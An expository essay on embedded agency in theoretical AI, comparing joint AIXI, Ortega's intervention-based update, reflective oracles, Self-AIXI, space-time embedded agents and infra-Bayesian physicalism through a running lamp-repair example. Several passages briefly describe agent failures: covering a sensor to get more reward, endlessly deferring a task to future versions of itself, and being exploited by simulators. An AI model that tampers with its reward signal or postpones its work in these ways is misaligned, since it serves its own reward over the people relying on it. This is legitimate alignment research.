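The most direct way to embed AIXI is to have it predict its own actions along with its inputs. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analyse this agent, which they call joint AIXI. It applies the universal prior $\xi_U$ to the whole sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, where each input $e_t$ consists of an observation and a reward. After history $h$ and action $a_t$, it predicts the next input with

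$$\xi_U(e_t\mid ha_t)=\sum_i w_i(ha_t)\,\nu_i(e_t\mid ha_t),\qquad w_i(ha_t)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha_t)}{\xi_U(ha_t)}$$

Here $\nu_i$ is a hypothesis about actions and inputs together, with prior weight $w_i$. The weight $w_i(ha_t)$ rises if the hypothesis predicted the agent's action well. Joint AIXI then plans as AIXI does, so it treats each action it considers as evidence about the world.

Suppose an agent can either repair a lamp or bring in a battery lamp, which works with probability 0.5 whatever the state of the wiring. It has two hypotheses:

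| Hypothesis | Prior | Agent repairs | A repair lights the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| sound wiring | 0.5 | with probability 0.9 | with probability 0.8 |
| faulty wiring | 0.5 | with probability 0.1 | never |

An agent that doesn't treat its own action as evidence gives "repair" an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so it brings in the battery lamp. An agent that does treat it as evidence uses the probability of sound wiring given "repair", which is 0.9. The expected utility of "repair" is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the agent repairs.

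If the wiring is faulty and the agent faces the same choice every day, its mistake grows at first. The agent takes each of its own repair attempts as a sign that repairs work, so each attempt multiplies the odds of sound wiring by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Each failure multiplies them by only 0.2, so the odds rise by a factor of 1.8 with every failed repair.

Joint AIXI would also consider a hypothesis in which the wiring is faulty and the agent always repairs. This hypothesis predicts the repairs and the failures perfectly. If it starts with a thousandth of the prior weight, an agent that plans one day at a time switches to the battery lamp after four failures.

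The problem would not arise if the prior treated the agent and the environment as independent. Wyeth and Hutter show that joint AIXI's predictions then reduce to a mixture of environments equivalent to AIXI's, up to a constant factor. The general joint prior does not assume independence, so they ask whether an agent using it can always learn what its actions do.

### An environment that copies the action

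Their test uses an almost trivial environment in which the agent chooses 0 or 1, observes nothing and receives its choice as a reward. It is like a switch that turns a lamp off or on, with a reward of 1 when the lamp is lit.

AIXI's usual mixture learns this easily. If the program that copies the action has a weight of 1/1,000, the mixture gives the complete sequence of rewards a probability of at least 1/1,000, however long the sequence gets, so it can't keep making large errors forever.

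Joint AIXI's mixture has no such guarantee. Wyeth and Hutter use an earlier theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about binary sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before it. For some of these sequences, the universal prior's probability for the repeated bit falls below some fixed number less than 1 infinitely often, so it doesn't converge to 1. If that number is 0.9, a hundred such steps reduce the probability of the complete reward sequence to less than 0.00003. In the limit, the sequence's probability goes to 0.

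If the agent renormalises its predictions at each step so that they add up to 1, the probability of the correct reward instead converges to 1 for every sequence of actions. More generally, Wyeth and Hutter show that the renormalised version learns any deterministic environment that has a computable lower approximation, provided the environment never stops producing inputs.

Together, the two theorems explain what goes wrong in the copying environment. Since the correct reward gets nearly all the probability after rescaling, joint AIXI must give little probability to the wrong one. It might give the correct reward 0.6 and the wrong one 0.001, leaving 0.399 unassigned. Rescaling raises the 0.6 to 0.998. So joint AIXI learns that the lamp won't do the opposite of what the switch commands, but it still leaves some probability unassigned, which represents the chance of no further input. If its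 utility function treats this missing probability as death, it may treat a harmless switch as dangerous.

Renormalising may not help with a repair that works with probability 0.8. Wyeth and Hutter think their positive result probably doesn't extend to random environments, though the question remains open.

The negative result is also limited, because its proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and the sequence of actions that defeats the predictor is uncomputable. The real joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce such a sequence. But its policy is uncomputable too, so we can't conclude that it never will just because the sequence is uncomputable. Wyeth and Hutter therefore don't know whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments.

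Another possible mixture keeps the joint hypotheses but changes their weights only according to how well they predict inputs. Up to a constant factor, it gives every sequence of inputs at least as much probability as AIXI's mixture does. It can therefore learn the copying environment without discarding hypotheses that connect the agent to its surroundings.

### Actions as interventions

*A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments* (Ortega, 2010) keeps the agent's uncertainty about its own policy but doesn't let its actions count as evidence about the environment. Ortega follows Judea Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing. If we see that a barometer has fallen, we learn something about the weather, but if we push the needle down ourselves, we learn nothing about it.

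Suppose each parameter $\theta$ specifies a possible environment and the policy the agent should use there. After an action, Ortega leaves the probabilities of everything that came before it unchanged, sets the probability of that action to 1, and keeps the rules for what follows. The agent's beliefs about $\theta$ then depend only on how well each environment predicted the observations:

$$P(\theta\mid h)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\prod_{\tau}P(o_\tau\mid\theta,h_{<\tau}a_\tau)$$

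Here $h_{<\tau}$ is the history before step $\tau$. In the wiring example, a failed repair lowers the probability of sound wiring from 1/2 to 1/6. If the agent also counted its own decision to repair as evidence, the same failure would raise the probability to 0.64.

The agent acts by what Ortega calls the Bayesian control rule:

$$P(a\mid h)=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid h)\,P(a\mid\theta,h)$$

The agent draws one $\theta$ at random according to its current beliefs and follows the policy for that $\theta$. With the probabilities in the table, it repairs with probability 0.5 at first and 0.23 after one failed repair.

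The designer specifies the goal by writing a policy for each environment, and the control rule doesn't use a utility function after that. Ortega wants the agent to be able to act without first computing an optimal policy, but this can lower expected utility. The first choice has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45, while always bringing in the battery lamp would give 0.5. Ortega proves that the rule converges to the right policy only under restrictive conditions.

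If the agent is certain of its policy, Ortega's update and ordinary conditioning agree, because an action that was already certain can't reveal anything. They also agree if the policy is independent of the environment. They differ when the agent's choice is connected to something outside it. For example, two robots that run the same program will make the same choice, but a robot that treats its action as an intervention ignores this connection.

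### Reflective oracles

Joint AIXI's action sequence isn't drawn from any of its hypotheses. Its hypotheses can be computably approximated from below, while AIXI-like planning needs more computing power than those approximations do. An agent no more powerful than its hypotheses could include itself among them, but predicting itself may then lead to a contradiction. For example, if a machine predicts whether it will turn on a lamp and then does the opposite, neither prediction can be right.

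A reflective oracle avoids this by answering at random where any definite answer would be wrong. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the idea in 2015. Unlike a halting oracle, a reflective oracle answers questions about the probable outputs of machines that can use the same oracle. If the contrary machine asks whether it is more likely than not to turn on the lamp, the oracle can say yes half the time. The machine then turns the lamp on with probability 1/2, so neither answer is definitely false.

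Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used a reflective oracle to build reflective AIXI, which has the same level of uncomputability as its hypotheses. It can therefore assign positive probability to its own behaviour, so there is no reason to treat its actions as adversarial. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent and perhaps underrated approach, mainly because some reflective oracle is limit computable. A randomised program can therefore approximate reflective AIXI better and better, a stronger result than anyone has shown for AIXI.

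Reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power at each step. It knows every consequence of its beliefs, while an embedded agent has to act before it has finished calculating. Wyeth and Hutter also find it unclear how reflective AIXI would treat a chance to improve its own program, since an agent with unlimited computing power gains nothing from faster code.

### Self-AIXI

In Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues proposed in 2023, the agent is uncertain about its own policy and, separately, about its environment. It plans only one step ahead. For each available action, it estimates the total future reward if it takes that action now and then behaves as it predicts it will.

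Suppose the agent can buy a bulb today and fit it tomorrow, which would certainly light the lamp. AIXI assumes it will take the best action tomorrow, so buying the bulb scores 1. If Self-AIXI gives itself a 0.6 probability of fitting the bulb, buying scores 0.6. An agent that often forgets to finish its plans has good reason to use the lower figure.

Self-AIXI's framework requires an optimal policy to be among those the agent considers possible for itself. Wyeth and Hutter report that reflective oracles make this condition easy to meet. Self-AIXI also assumes that its policy and its environment are independent. This assumption keeps it from making joint AIXI's mistake about the wiring, but also from learning about a similar robot by examining its own choices.

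### Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* drops the independence assumption. Its agents consider possible universes, each of which includes both the agent and everything around it. If two agents have similar programs, one agent's choice is evidence about the other's. Agents can have similar programs because they come from the same training process or because they found the same solution separately.

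The universal prior gives more weight to universes with such connections. If a robot's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, two unrelated programs of that length take about 2,000 bits, but two copies of the same program take only slightly more than 1,000. A universe with copies therefore has far more prior weight than a particular universe with two unrelated programs. The paper proves that under this prior, the agent's policy and its environment always share some information.

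This matters for the two robots with spare bulbs, each of which gets one hour of light by keeping its bulb and three if the other sends one. Suppose a robot is 70 percent sure that the other runs the same program, and otherwise expects it to send its bulb with probability 0.5. If the robot sends its own bulb, the other sends one with probability 0.85, for an expected 3 × 0.85 = 2.55 hours. If it keeps its bulb, that probability falls to 0.15, for an expected 1 + 3 × 0.15 = 1.45 hours, so it does better to send. Sending is better whenever it raises the probability that the other robot sends by more than 1/3. A strong enough correlation can therefore replace the proof, required earlier, that the robots' programs agree.

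The same kind of reasoning misled the agent about the wiring because the agent lacked an accurate model of its own policy. Once it has learned that it repairs lamps in every house, a repair in this house is no evidence about the wiring here. The framework therefore requires a grain of truth, meaning that the actual universe, including the agent, has a positive prior probability. The paper uses reflective oracles to construct agents that meet this condition while considering every computable universe.

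With a grain of truth, the agents' predictions converge to the true probabilities of what happens. The paper proves that their behaviour converges to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best one according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs may be wrong about actions nobody takes. If both robots always keep their bulbs, they may predict the results of keeping accurately without knowing what would happen if they sent one. The paper also defines an embedded equilibrium based on the true similarities between the agents, but the convergence result is for the subjective version.

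These repairs change how the agent predicts its own behaviour and how that behaviour relates to the world, but the goal is still a reward that the agent receives. An agent that knows exactly where it is and what program it runs will still cover the lamp's sensor if that produces more reward.

### An agent as bits on the world's tape

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring remove the boundary between agent and environment in two steps. In their 2011 paper, the environment could read and change the agent's code. They now let it change the agent's memory too, although an external computer of unlimited speed still runs the code. They call such an agent space-embedded.

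Even this agent can't be the best in every environment. For any particular program, there is an environment that detects it, gives it a reward of 0 forever, and gives every other program a reward of 1. So no reward-seeking agent eventually does as well as every other agent in all environments.

In the second step, the environment also runs the agent. We can picture the environment as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine uses this tape like any other part of its memory. Actions and observations disappear from the formalism, and only the contents of the agent's tape, $\pi_1,\pi_2,\ldots$, remain:

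$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

The distribution $\rho$ describes how the universe changes the tape, $u$ is the utility, and $\gamma_t$ is its weight at step $t$. The best agent is the initial program $\pi_1$ with the highest value among all programs up to a certain length. This limit corresponds to the number of bits the agent's programmers are willing to write.

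Unlike AIXI, an agent that is part of the world it models takes time to think. Suppose one program plans for three hours and then repairs the lamp with probability 0.9, while another starts at once and succeeds with probability 0.8. If computation took no time, the first program would be better. But if the robot's battery lasts two hours, the first program is worth 0 and the second 0.8.

The utility function belongs to whoever evaluates the programs, and the agent need not contain it. In Orseau and Ring's example, the universe is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Utility is 1 while a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives and 0 once it is gone. Other patterns may drift in and destroy the heart, so the best initial arrangement of cells may need sophisticated defences, but none of those cells has to represent the goal of survival.

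Although the formula refers only to the agent's tape, Orseau and Ring note that $\pi_t$ can stand for the entire environment after the first step. The utility function could then count all the live cells in the grid or lit lamps in the world, though the designer would still have to specify which patterns in $\rho$ are lamps.

The formula also doesn't require a theory of how the agent should reason about itself. It gives a higher value to programs that do this well. Demski and Garrabrant object that this defines intelligence in terms of an extremely intelligent designer who considers the universe from outside and selects a program to put in it, which an agent already inside can't do. Wyeth and Hutter think the model captures all the problems of embeddedness but makes so few assumptions that it may not be a useful theory. Orseau and Ring concede that we know far too little about $\rho$, which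 stands for our universe.

A 2014 working paper by Fallenstein and Soares examines what happens when such an agent treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2014), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, they study one model based on formal logic and find two ways for simple designs to fail:

- In the procrastination paradox, an agent can put off an important task forever. Suppose it may light the lamp today or leave this to tomorrow's version of itself. If it trusts that version to get the lamp lit, it can wait. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and the lamp stays dark.
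- The Löbian obstacle prevents the agent from approving even obviously safe changes to its code. To trust a successor that acts on whatever it proves, the agent wants to prove that everything its own proof system proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that could prove this about every statement could prove every statement, including false ones.

In Mennen's example, the agent that always waits has no best time to act. Here, acting today would be fine, and the agent waits only because of its unfounded trust in its successors. Demski and Garrabrant report that the known ways around both problems work only for limited kinds of agents, such as those that aim for a fixed level of success instead of the maximum.

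### Utility over running computations

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, propose an agent that starts from a description of the universe in which it has no special place. They object that a Cartesian agent must learn, in addition to the laws of physics, a bridge rule that specifies which physical events are its observations and how its commands affect the world. Even if the laws of physics are simple, the rule that picks out one robot's camera and motors is complex.

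This encourages strange beliefs. "Every pixel goes black" is a simple event for an agent that sees through a camera, so a change in the laws of physics triggered by that event takes only a few extra bits to describe. The agent would have to take seriously the idea that putting a towel over its camera could change the laws of physics. A civilisation elsewhere could also exploit the agent by simulating its experiences with a simpler bridge rule. The agent might conclude that it is in the simulation and take an action that benefits the simulators.

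Kosoy and Appel's hypotheses combine a belief about physics with a belief about the outputs of programs. Their "bridge transform" derives from each hypothesis which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the program's output could not be different without the physical facts also being different.

Suppose the agent doesn't know whether a program $p$ outputs 0 or 1. Under one hypothesis, a lamp is lit if $p$ outputs 1 and dark if it outputs 0. When the lamp is lit, the output can't be 0, so the universe must be running $p$. Under another hypothesis, the lamp is lit whatever $p$ outputs, so the universe may not be running $p$.

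A single probability distribution can't express the uncertainty about outputs that this requires. If the agent were already certain that $p$ outputs 1, no other output would be possible, and $p$ would count as running in every universe. Giving each output a probability of 1/2 doesn't help, because changing an output from 0 to 1 would raise the probability of 1 above the 1/2 that the hypothesis allows, and $p$ would again count as running. Kosoy and Appel therefore use sets of probability distributions, as when missing probability is treated as ignorance, and judge a policy by its worst-case expected loss.

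The loss depends on what programs output and on which of those outputs the physical world fixes. A selfish agent's loss can depend on runs of its own program, each with a particular history as input. For a goal about diamonds, the relevant programs are simulations of the physics in which the designer defined "diamond". The set of programs stays the same when physical theories change, so the loss remains defined through an ontological crisis.

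The designer still has to choose the right simulation, and under the theory, any exact run of that simulation appears to be valuable. A computer simulating the room with the lamp lit would be valuable for the same reason as the real room. A designer who wants light to read by might not accept this, because a simulated lamp doesn't light the real room.

The agent's policy also counts for a history only if the universe has actually run the agent's program at every earlier step of that history. This differs from updateless decision theory, which would also make the agent responsible for copies with false memories. Kosoy and Appel argue that an agent must trust its own memory to learn, but they regard their definition as tentative. They have not proved that their agent learns faster than a Cartesian one.

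### The monotonicity principle

The theory places an unusual restriction on goals. If the universe runs more computations, the loss may fall or stay the same, but it may not rise. Suppose a selfish agent can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Its loss $L$ must satisfy

$$L(\text{neither})\ge L(\text{red only})\ge L(\text{both}),\qquad L(\text{neither})\ge L(\text{green only})\ge L(\text{both})$$

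An agent is allowed to assign a loss of 10 to being in neither room, 6 to being in only the red room, 3 to being in only the green room and 2 to being in both. It is not allowed to prefer not existing to being in the red room, however it values the green room.

This is because the bridge transform can show that the universe must be running $p$, but never that it isn't. Under the hypothesis in which the lamp is lit either way, both possibilities remain open, and the agent assumes the worse one. If the agent prefers $p$ to run, it assumes that $p$ isn't running, so it can still tell this hypothesis apart from the one in which the lamp depends on $p$. If it disliked $p$'s running, it would assume that $p$ runs under both hypotheses, and would have no reason to prefer a universe in which the lamp is unconnected to $p$.

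An agent can still prefer a dark room to a lit one. If $p$ simulates the room, the loss can be lower when $p$ outputs "dark" than when it outputs "lit". But the agent must consider having no room at least as bad as having either one.

In this framework, the destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world never makes things worse, however much suffering it contains. For a selfish agent, nothing is worse than death, and another copy of itself never does harm. In the discussion of the post, a reader objected that people can easily imagine outcomes worse than death, and asked how the framework could represent them. The authors' short answer was "I don't know". A later comment calls this the strongest objection to the theory and adds that every known solution requires accepting something philosophically strange.

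Another commenter defends the principle by suggesting that the human preference for death over some kinds of suffering is a side effect of evolution. Strong aversion to suffering usually helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and an ideal agent might not share the occasional wish not to exist. The commenter admits this is speculative. Even if true, it explains only how people came to have the preference. An agent meant to act on people's behalf would still need a way to represent it.
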